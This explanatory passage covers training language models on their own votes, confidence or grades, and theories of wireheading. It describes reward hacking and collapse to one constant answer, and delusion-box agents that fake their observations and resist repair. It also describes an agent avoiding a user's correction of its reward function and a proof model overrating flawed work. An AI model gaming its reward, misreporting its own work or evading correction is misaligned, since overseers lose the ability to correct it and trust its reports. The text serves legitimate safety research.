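A stored standard still begins with people's feedback. In 2025 several research groups trained language models on mathematical problems without human ratings or an answer key. They rewarded a model either for being confident in its solution or for reaching the same answer on several attempts. Both methods rely on a model being more likely to be right when it is confident. That is often true before training, and the early results were surprisingly good, but a model can also learn to be confident in wrong answers.

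### Training without an answer key

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so several attempts at a problem can end in different answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use these differences to replace the answer key. Each round of their method, Self-Rewarded Training, has four steps:

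1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. A program reads the final answer from each solution and finds the most common answer to each problem.
3. A solution earns 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
4. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In symbols, the *majority-vote reward* for a solution y is

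r(y) = 1 if answer(y) = the most frequent of answer(y₁), …, answer(y_N), otherwise 0

where y₁ to y_N are the model's own solutions to the same problem. If 20 of the 32 solutions end in "12", the average reward is 0.625. Those 20 are 0.375 above the average and the other 12 are 0.625 below it. When all 32 agree, no solution is above or below the average, and the problem has nothing more to teach.

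Training with an answer key follows the same steps, except that the reward depends on the correct answer instead of the most common one.

Yuxin Zuo and colleagues proposed the same reward in *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning. They train a model on the test questions without the answers.

### Scoring confidence directly

Voting needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers, but two good essays on one subject will never match. Rewards based on the model's probabilities avoid the comparison. The best known is *self-certainty*, which Xuandong Zhao and colleagues used in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), calling their method Intuitor. It is

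r(y) = (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

where T is the number of tokens in the solution, pₜ is the model's set of probabilities for token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. KL divergence measures how far pₜ is from U. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each term equals

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) · Σ log(V·p(v))

where the sum runs over every token v. A second reward is the negative of the *token entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

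r(y) = −(1/T) · Σ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σ p(v)·log p(v)

The table gives both rewards for a single step and a vocabulary of only two tokens, using natural logarithms.

| Probabilities of the two tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | −0.06 |

The entropy reward and self-certainty both rise as the model becomes surer. The entropy reward can never exceed 0, while self-certainty keeps growing as the less likely token's probability approaches zero. Two simpler rewards use only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. One multiplies these probabilities, and the other, called *trajectory-level entropy*, averages their logarithms.

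None of these formulas refers to the problem's correct answer. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that maximising the token-entropy reward is the same as minimising the model's uncertainty. It also proves that the self-certainty and trajectory-level entropy rewards reduce uncertainty, but only for an idealised policy in which training can adjust each choice separately.

### What the early gains consist of

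Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on three collections of problems. Its accuracy on tests it had not trained on peaked at about double the original. On two of the collections, training on votes did as well as training with the correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, which contains about 17,400 competition problems, training on votes reached 75% of the accuracy from training with the correct answers.

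*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same early success in a smaller model. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually come from an answer key or an automatic test.) In *Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, TTRL raised another model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 29.1% to about 46.7%.

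A model can improve this much without learning any new mathematics. Suppose it faces 100 problems. On 60 of them, its most common answer is correct and appears in half of its attempts. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and the correct one appears in a fifth of its attempts. A single attempt is right 38% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, even though the model now always fails on the 40 problems it used to solve occasionally.

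A user could have got the same 60% from the untrained model by taking a vote among many attempts. Shafayat and colleagues found that models trained on the test questions did better than a vote among the untrained model's answers, but only by a limited amount. Much of the benefit of training is therefore that the model needs one attempt instead of many, which saves computing time.

The doubled accuracy on new problems needs further explanation, because the model had never voted on those problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the early improvement in their own models to better instruction-following, such as putting the final answer where the grading program looks for it. The models' reasoning improved only a little.

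### How training sharpens a model's answers

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the risk by *sharpening*, the concentration of probability on answers the model already favoured. Their derivation starts from a common training objective, which rewards the new policy but penalises it for moving away from the old one:

maximise E[r(y)] − β·KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward stays fixed, the best new policy is

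new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A solution with the majority answer has a reward of 1, so its probability grows by a factor of exp(1/β) before the division by Z. Every other solution has a reward of 0, and its factor is 1. If p is the majority answer's total probability, a full update changes it to

p* = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

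This multiplies the majority answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. Suppose a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong and has a probability of 40%, while the correct answer has a probability of 35%.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
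| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

If the correct answer had held the lead of five percentage points instead, it would have risen to 93%. That lead decides the outcome, and nothing in the reward could reverse it.

The odds can multiply repeatedly because this derivation measures the penalty from the latest policy. Some developers measure it from the original model instead, which limits the total increase in the odds to a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 1, the wrong answer's probability would then rise no higher than 64%. But Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, and Zhang and colleagues to 0.005. Even 0.005 allows a factor of e²⁰⁰, which is too high to be a meaningful limit.

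### The theorem and its assumptions

He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, so the model eventually gives only the answer it favoured at the start. As stated in the main text, the theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that its probability rises at every step.

A steady rise is not enough, however. A probability that went from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on would rise for ever without passing 50%. The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger assumption. Real training moves only part of the way to p* at each step, so the appendix writes the update as

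pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + ηₖ·(p* − pₖ)

and requires the fraction ηₖ to stay above some fixed positive number. That rules out the example with ever smaller steps. If each step covers a tenth of the distance, the wrong answer in the table still reaches 93%, but after about 40 steps instead of three.

One inequality in the proof is also reversed. It implies that, with β = 1, a full update leaves all the other answers with at most 37% of their previous combined share. In the table, the first update reduces that share from 60% to 36%, or 59% of its previous value. The conclusion still holds because the fraction that remains shrinks with each update (59%, then 47%, then 41%), so the share still goes to zero.

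The researchers tested the prediction by training on single problems, with 1,024 solutions at each step to make the vote reliable. On four randomly chosen problems, the most common answer never changed, and its share of the vote rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% over 50 steps. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result, that a majority-vote reward drives the most probable answer's probability to 1 and leads to reward hacking when that answer is wrong.

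He and colleagues give only a proof sketch for the other confidence rewards. The sketch covers rewards that favour outputs to which the model already assigns the highest probability, such as the product of token probabilities. It does not cover self-certainty, which rewards distance from a uniform distribution and needs a separate analysis.

The theorem describes one problem at a time, so it cannot explain a later fall in accuracy. In the example with 100 problems, sharpening every majority answer would raise accuracy from 38% to 60% and keep it there. Accuracy could fall back only if the model's most common answers changed, which the first assumption excludes. In practice they can change because one network answers all the problems, so an update for one problem also affects the others.

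### The rise and the fall

Accuracy eventually falls in long training runs with these rewards. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model previously trained only to predict text, on the DAPO problems and tested it on three mathematics competitions. At first, rewarding agreement with the majority vote produced similar improvements to rewarding correct answers. The majority-vote reward then kept rising while test accuracy fell, and the votes matched the correct answers to the training problems less and less often.

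To test whether poor settings caused this, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of solutions per problem for five rewards. Some choices delayed the decline considerably, but nearly every run degraded eventually. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak between steps 400 and 600 on the same collection of problems, while training with the correct answers continued to help.

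Zhang and colleagues found a much earlier peak when they trained three base models with self-certainty and the two entropy rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. As the models' confidence increased, they used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "because". These words tend to appear where a model has low confidence in what comes next, so a reward for certainty discourages them. They also mark where a solution changes direction or gives a reason. Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised for mathematics, was an exception, and its accuracy was still rising when training ended.

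### Shorter, longer or always the same

The form of the collapse depends on the reward. He et al. found that rewarding the product of token probabilities made solutions very short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 10 tokens receives a reward of about 0.35 and one of 100 tokens receives about 0.00003, so the reward favours brevity above all.

Averaging over the tokens removes that incentive but creates one to pad the solution with predictable text. A solution with 10 tokens of reasoning, each with a probability of 0.5, has an average log-probability of −0.69. Adding 90 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.99, raises the average to −0.08. Both entropy rewards led to this kind of padding.

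Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly in those tests and did not collapse during the first pass through the data. Majority voting can still fail, because it only compares the model's answers with one another. A model that tries to solve each problem and gives its most common answer 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.7, while a model that answers "1" to every problem gets a reward of 1. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs of their collapsed model and found essentially random tokens, followed by almost the same final answer for every problem.

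This comes close to wireheading, since the model produces both the answers and the key used to grade them. But nobody tampers with the program that compares them, and it still works as designed.

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two failures in one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. With a reward for agreement, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. Its solutions became longer and more random. With self-certainty, solutions shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100, and entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 by step 60. Self-certainty failed much faster here than in the experiments by He and colleagues, who had tuned the settings for each reward separately.

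### Amplifying errors and improving anyway

To see what happens inside a run, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 randomly chosen problems for 100 rounds, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They then checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token. Training turned a wrong answer into a right one in two cases and a right answer into a wrong one in one case. In the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it already had.

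Training on a wrong answer can still help with other problems. The researchers trained the model separately on six problems where its highest-scoring solution was mostly wrong. Each time, it began to solve the same two problems, which it had not trained on. These two were a favourable choice of test because they had also improved in the earlier experiment.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues selected 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of training on votes, none of the majority answers to these problems was correct. The model's scores on two mathematics competitions still rose. Better formatting, which Zhang and colleagues observed in their models, could explain some of this increase.

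Whatever the mechanism, the result weakens the case for using votes as a quality standard. The model improved even though its reward was wrong on almost every training problem, so higher test scores are poor evidence that a reward measures quality.

### Why some models last longer

Zhang and colleagues found that these rewards helped base models but did little for models with further training in following instructions, and sometimes made them worse. They connect this to entropy. A base model starts out more uncertain, so a reward for certainty has more to change. To test the idea, they made intermediate models by mixing the two sets of weights,

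mixed weights = r × instruction-tuned weights + (1 − r) × base weights

and trained these mixtures on self-certainty. The results agreed with their account, in which a high starting entropy leaves room for improvement.

He et al. found almost the opposite when they measured how long models could train before failing. With majority-vote training, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B lost nearly all agreement between its rewards and the correct ones by step 200. A related model that had been trained on worked solutions kept the agreement above 80% throughout. A base model from the Llama family failed by step 40, sooner than a version with further training. In both families, the base model had the higher entropy. The two findings are compatible if an uncertain model gains more at first but has less knowledge to keep its votes correct.

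How well these rewards work also depends on the subject. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. The Qwen models, which had seen a great deal of mathematics before this training, could learn from these rewards in mathematics and science, but not reliably on the graph puzzles. The Llama models did not learn reliably from them in any of the three subjects.

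The failing models produced more varied solutions than the successful ones, although Rahman and colleagues had expected their range to be too narrow. The failing models also more often reached a correct answer through steps that did not support it. After the researchers gave a small Llama model more mathematical text, followed by worked examples with explicit reasoning, it learned from the same weak rewards, so the material that made its own judgement usable came from outside the model.

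He and colleagues propose using the collapse as a measurement. They define the *Model Collapse Step* as the step at which agreement between the votes' rewards and the correct rewards falls below 1%. For seven models, under settings chosen to hasten the collapse, it came between steps 14 and 195. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key, and the test needed less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. Identifying the step requires an answer key, because the definition compares the votes' rewards with the correct ones, although the researchers say the test requires no correct answers.

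### Stopping early or holding the votes still

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the decline. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small set was enough. This method needs labels to decide when to stop, though not to compute the reward.

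Another of their remedies, which needs no correct answers, is to have the model vote once on every problem before the training run and use the stored votes throughout. A model that gave one answer to everything would score badly, because the stored answers differ from problem to problem. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as good as with fresh votes. Like a frozen reward model, the stored votes prevent the agent from changing its standard, but they also preserve any mistakes in it.

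Keeping the votes fixed does not make unlimited training safe. He and colleagues collected votes from eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, then updated the model 1,024 times without generating new solutions. The reward reached its maximum while accuracy on three competitions fell to zero. They intended this as an extreme case, and reusing old solutions may have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

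Easier problems also delay the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model for three passes over the easiest third of DAPO without reward hacking. It was about as accurate as a model trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. They could choose the easy problems without an answer key by taking those where the most common answer had the largest share of the votes. But training only on easy problems leaves out the hard ones, for which people are least able to supply an answer key.

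### Training on a few problems

Small collections of problems also seem to be safer. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems. Accuracy stayed stable with 128 or fewer, but with 512 or more the model always ended up reward hacking. They repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds and got the same pattern.

They suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems. Shafayat and colleagues add that a small collection of problems stops providing a training signal. Once the model answers each of the 30 problems on an AIME test the same way every time, every solution has the average reward, so the rewards no longer favour one solution over another. A large collection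 keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, and the model could make them agree by giving the same answer to every problem.

This makes votes suitable for test-time training, where a model adapts to the questions in front of it. On a test of 40 problems, He and colleagues' model improved and then levelled off, and its accuracy on another competition also rose. The method is useful for getting more out of a model's existing knowledge, but less promising for long training on new material, which was the original attraction of doing without labels.

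### Combining two rewards

Agreement and self-certainty fail in different ways, so Joarder and colleagues combined them. Their agreement reward for a solution is the share of readable answers that match its answer. If the model writes seven solutions, all with readable answers, a solution whose answer appears four times gets 0.57 and one whose answer appears twice gets 0.29. They rescaled each reward separately within the group of seven so that the one with larger numbers wouldn't dominate, then weighted the two equally.

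Training with both rewards lasted longer than with either alone, but the model still collapsed. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. A model can still satisfy both rewards by giving the same short answer every time with complete confidence, and the collapsed model did write short, template-like solutions.

The researchers therefore added a penalty called KL-Cov. For each token it multiplies two differences,

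(log-probability − average log-probability) × (advantage − average advantage)

where a token's *advantage* is its solution's combined score after the rescaling. The product is large for tokens that the model already finds likely and that belong to high-scoring solutions. Reinforcing these tokens narrows the model's choices fastest. The penalty discourages changes to the probabilities of the 2% of tokens with the largest products and leaves the rest alone.

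The table gives each model's final accuracy on GSM8K as a percentage of the best accuracy it had reached.

| Model | Steps | Correct answers | Self-certainty alone | Both rewards and KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 97.8 |

At step 160, the smallest model solved 68.3% of GSM8K problems with the full method, compared with 22.4% for self-certainty alone and 74.9% for training with the correct answers. On each of the harder AIME tests, the 3-billion-parameter model solved one fewer problem with the penalty than without it.

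Joarder and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they describe the result as resistance to collapse, not immunity. The penalty limits how quickly the model narrows its choices but contains no information about which answers are correct. A model that confidently and consistently gave the same wrong answer would still earn a high reward.

### Asking the model to check

Other remedies have the model examine its answers instead of counting them. Wu and colleagues observe that the correct answer to a hard problem is often in the minority. Their method takes one solution for each distinct answer, shortens it to its main steps and has the model choose the most plausible. In the earlier example, this check could select the correct answer with 35% over the wrong one with 40%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than with votes. Because the test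 has only 30 problems, that difference is fewer than three problems.

*CoVerRL* (2026) keeps the majority vote but adds a check. One model alternates between generator and verifier. The generator writes several solutions and finds the most common answer. The verifier then judges a sample of the solutions that reached that answer, and the model trains on the problem only if the verifier approves more than half of the sample. The verifier also judges a solution with the least common answer, which is probably wrong, and the generator tries to correct whatever the verifier rejects. This can catch a popular answer with a visible flaw, but not a mistake that the model makes in both roles.

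He and colleagues tested how much a model can improve by checking its own answers alone. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, reaching 36 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that (5 + 7) × 3 = 36 takes only two calculations. The model wrote an expression and was then prompted to judge whether it was correct, and its yes-or-no verdict became the reward. They trained two base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others.

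Both did much better than with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the checker. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above half, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. Above half is a low standard for yes-or-no verdicts, since random guessing would be right half the time.

The outcome depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two versions of the checking prompt. An instruction-tuned version of the same model learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just above 60% to over 80%.

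He and colleagues class this reward as external because checking a sum is so much easier than finding one. It is intrinsic by the definition used here, since the model grades its own answer without any other program or person. Because grading is unusually easy on this task, the experiment provides little evidence about work that is as hard to judge as to produce.

### Checks from outside

The other external rewards that He and colleagues describe do come from outside the model. A computer can run a program against its tests, or check a proposed integral by evaluating it at a few points. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Lean can check in seconds a proof that may take a mathematician weeks to find. He and colleagues consider these rewards more promising for long training, because a compiler or proof assistant stays just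 as reliable as the model's work becomes more sophisticated.

Other rewards are based on existing text. A model reads part of a document, predicts the next words and earns a reward if they match. This requires no labeling, and the model cannot change the text by becoming more confident in its prediction. However, the people who wrote the text set the standard, so an unusual but better continuation would count as an error.

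All these checks replace an internal signal with an external one that the model cannot sway through flattery, such as the result of running a program's tests. The model can still exploit weak tests, for instance by writing code that handles only the cases they contain. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem is worth proving, and no comparable program can determine whether a summary is accurate and readable.

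## Agents that grade their own work

A model that grades its own summaries doesn't need a program to recognise good ones. But because its reward depends on those grades, it could earn more by giving a higher grade without improving the summary. Theorists worked out what a capable agent might do with control over its own reward years before anyone trained language models on their own grades.

### The delusion box

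Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine an agent with a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program, d, for the box to run. If the world produces the observation w, the agent receives

o = d(w)

At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. If the agent programs it to show a reward of 1, the agent sees a reward of 1 whatever has happened outside.

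Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ mainly in what they value. Each weighs every computable world that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could do this, so the agents represent a limit that better planners might approach.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Shows itself the maximum reward |
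| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, preferably soon | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Mostly leaves it alone |

The reward-seeking agent has to believe in the box before it will rely on it. Let p be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least p. Ring and Orseau allow that honest work might earn the full reward of 1 if there is no box, so it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent must therefore prefer the box once

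p > 1/(2 − r̄)

This threshold is about 0.71 for an agent that expects 0.6 from honest work and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9, so an agent that does well honestly switches later but still switches eventually.

The goal-seeking agent can switch to the box on much weaker evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If honest work takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes three, the agent uses the box even when it puts the chance that the box exists only slightly above 1 in 128.

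The knowledge-seeking agent tries to reduce the total prior probability of the worlds that still fit its experience. It can't learn which world lies behind the box from observations it wrote itself, so it has to look outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Their argument is informal and covers an agent that already knows its environment. They expect a learning agent to behave the same way, but they don't show that it would.

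Resisting the box doesn't make knowledge a standard of good work, though. This agent would be drawn to a screen of coin flips, just as an agent rewarded for prediction error would, because each flip roughly halves the probability of the worlds that remain.

In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code. Once a reward-seeking agent has programmed the box, it receives a reward of 1 at every step, so only a change to its own program can reduce its reward. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a program that makes the box show zeros, the agent's best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. An agent that has wireheaded therefore has a reason to resist anyone who tries to repair it, and may be far from passive.

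### Scoring plans by the present standard

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between changing the reward function and changing the information that goes into it. Editing a grading program is an example of the first, and the delusion box is an example of the second.

The proposed remedy for the first is *current-reward-function optimisation*. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes it, the agent simulates where each plan would lead and scores the results with the reward function it has now. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 paper in which Schmidhuber considered programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. An ordinary agent at step k maximises

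Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later step t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. The modified agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

so that the present function, Θₖ, scores every future state.

Suppose the summary writer plans to write ten summaries that its present grader would score at 0.7 each, and it could edit the grader to score every summary at 1. An ordinary agent makes the edit because it raises the total score from 7 to 10. The modified agent gains nothing from the edit because it judges plans with its present grader, which still scores the summaries at 0.7 each. If the edit would lead it to write nonsense that the present grader scores at 0.1 each, the total falls to 1 and the agent rejects the plan.

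This can also give the agent a reason to protect its reward function from its owners. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user standing on the grid will correct the function if the agent comes past. The agent can also step on tiles that reverse the sign of either reward.

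| Agent | Treatment of its reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Uses the tiles to make both rewards +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | Leaves the tiles alone and doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

The second agent foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop gathering rocks, so it avoids correction. The third plans as if its present function would govern all its future actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out. It happens to pass the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. But because its plans rest on a false assumption, it may spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area only to take them out again. Which version is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental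 damage to the reward function or about losing the ability to correct it.

Both versions rely on assumptions that can fail. For example, if other people can read the agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The remedy also does not improve the present reward function. If the grader scores one-word summaries highest, an agent that judges every plan by that grader will keep writing them. An agent with a delusion box has no need to alter its reward function, because the function already gives full reward for the false observations the box produces.

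To deal with false observations, Bill Hibbard proposed calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Suppose the rock-pushing agent tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It knows what it has done, so its belief about where the real diamonds are doesn't change, and neither does its reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that this needs an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent without one will have simpler problems. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

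A reward function of this kind must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the first number would reward the opposite of what it used to. Byrnes's detector of thoughts about other people has the same problem.

These remedies change how an agent evaluates its plans. But training a language model on grades it gives itself makes highly graded outputs more likely, whether or not the model plans.

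### One model as writer and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) replaced human preferences with a model's own grades for two reasons. A model that learns only from human preferences may be limited by human ability, and a frozen reward model can't improve along with the model it trains. They used Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, as both writer and judge. The model wrote several replies to each request and scored them using a written judging prompt. Training made the higher-scoring replies more likely relative to the lower-scoring ones, and the improved model wrote and judged the next batch.

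After three rounds, the model ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard. Another language model makes the leaderboard's comparisons, so a high rank partly reflects preferences that models share. Yuan and colleagues also found that the model had become better at judging. The judging prompt and the human writing from which the model first learned to tell good replies from bad still came from outside.

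According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this method trains the model to write but not to judge, and a judge that stops improving eventually gives poor feedback and makes reward hacking more likely. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore added a third role, in which the same model evaluates its own judgements, and trained the model on the results.

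Despite the extra training, the judge's agreement with human preferences declined after the second round. On one measure, it rose from 57.7% after the first round to 66.6% after the second, then fell to 63.4% after the third and 63.0% after the fourth. Between the second and third rounds, however, the model's replies improved from 8.20 to 8.34 on a conversation test, so better replies are weak evidence of a better judge. The original method's agreement, with an added control on length, also peaked in the second round, at 64.1%.

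Some methods called self-rewarding don't require the model to state a grade. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its own reply. Like the confidence rewards for mathematics, this reward can make the model more likely to repeat its errors.

### Written principles

A judge can also work from explicit criteria. The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticises its own replies using written principles, and the developers use the critiques to produce training data. People still write the principles, but the model determines how they apply to each reply.

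Later systems often use *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for grading work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. A constitution gives criteria before anyone knows the task, while a rubric for a particular request fits the criteria to that request. For example, "be honest" might become "the summary contains no claim that is missing from the article". The second version is easier to check, but a person or model has to write it, and a model that wrote its own could choose criteria it already meets.

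Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, acts as its own critic on tasks with results that a computer can't check, such as writing a research report. According to Moonshot AI, the model gives feedback on these tasks based on rubrics. The company treats them separately from tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and competition programming.

According to *Kimi K2*, a summary of the system, the developers first trained the critic on existing collections of preferences. The model then wrote replies to general requests, and the critic ranked them by comparing two at a time against several sets of rubrics, some written by people. The critic had some discretion over how much each rubric counted. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept refining the critic with results from tasks that a computer can check.

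Kimi K2 thus relies on three external standards: the preference data, the rubrics and the checkable tasks. Only the checkable tasks keep supplying new evidence as the model changes. But they test whether the critic recognises correct mathematics and code, and a critic could become very good at that while still preferring a polished report with invented facts. The critic can also choose how to weigh the rubrics, which adds to the risk. Suppose one report scores 0.9 for style and 0.4 for accuracy, and another scores 0.6 for each. With equal weights, the first report wins by 0.65 to 0.6. If accuracy counts for two thirds, the second wins by 0.6 to about 0.57.

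### Paying for an accurate self-grade

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, made the accuracy of the self-grade part of the reward. Their model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a proof assistant such as Lean can't check directly. Mathematicians first scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to predict these scores, with the reward

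1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

The verifier could still earn full reward by correctly scoring a flawed proof as 0 while inventing the flaw it claimed to have found. Shao and colleagues therefore also had experts rate the verifier's criticisms and trained a second checker on those ratings. When they added this checker's score to the reward, its average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

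The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. When the researchers asked that model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found faults. They changed the reward to

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

provided that the output followed the required format. The self-assessment score depends on how close the model's grade is to the verifier's and on whether its analysis is sound. The table assumes a sound analysis wherever the two grades match.

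| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's self-grade | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model always loses some reward when it rates its proof higher than the verifier does, and it gets a small reward for admitting failure. It therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing the faults before it finishes.

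The reward still measures agreement with the verifier. If the verifier missed a fatal flaw and scored the proof 1, a model that detected the flaw and graded its proof 0 would earn 0.76, while one that overlooked the flaw or didn't report it would earn 1.

The system gradually took over the labelling from the experts. In the last two rounds of training, it labelled new proofs by running the verifier many times and using further checks to confirm any faults the verifier reported. It gave a proof full marks only if no run had found a genuine fault. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, and people also marked the final results. With a great deal of computing time per problem, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the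 best human score was 90.

This is the strongest case for self-grading among these systems, but it is also the furthest from an independent standard, because mathematicians defined the scale, trained the judges and checked the outcome. Mathematicians also agree far more about what makes a proof valid than editors do about what makes a summary good.

### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed every such anchor to see what would happen. They begin with a short proof about an agent that can manipulate its measured reward, which lies between 0 and 1. They assume that

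- one action, the manipulation, always produces a measured reward of 1
- honest work produces an average of at most r, which is less than 1
- the manipulation is available in every state.

An agent that always manipulates receives

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. This is the highest return possible. Now suppose the agent does one piece of honest work and then behaves as well as it can. It receives at most r for the work and γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so its return falls short by at least

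1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

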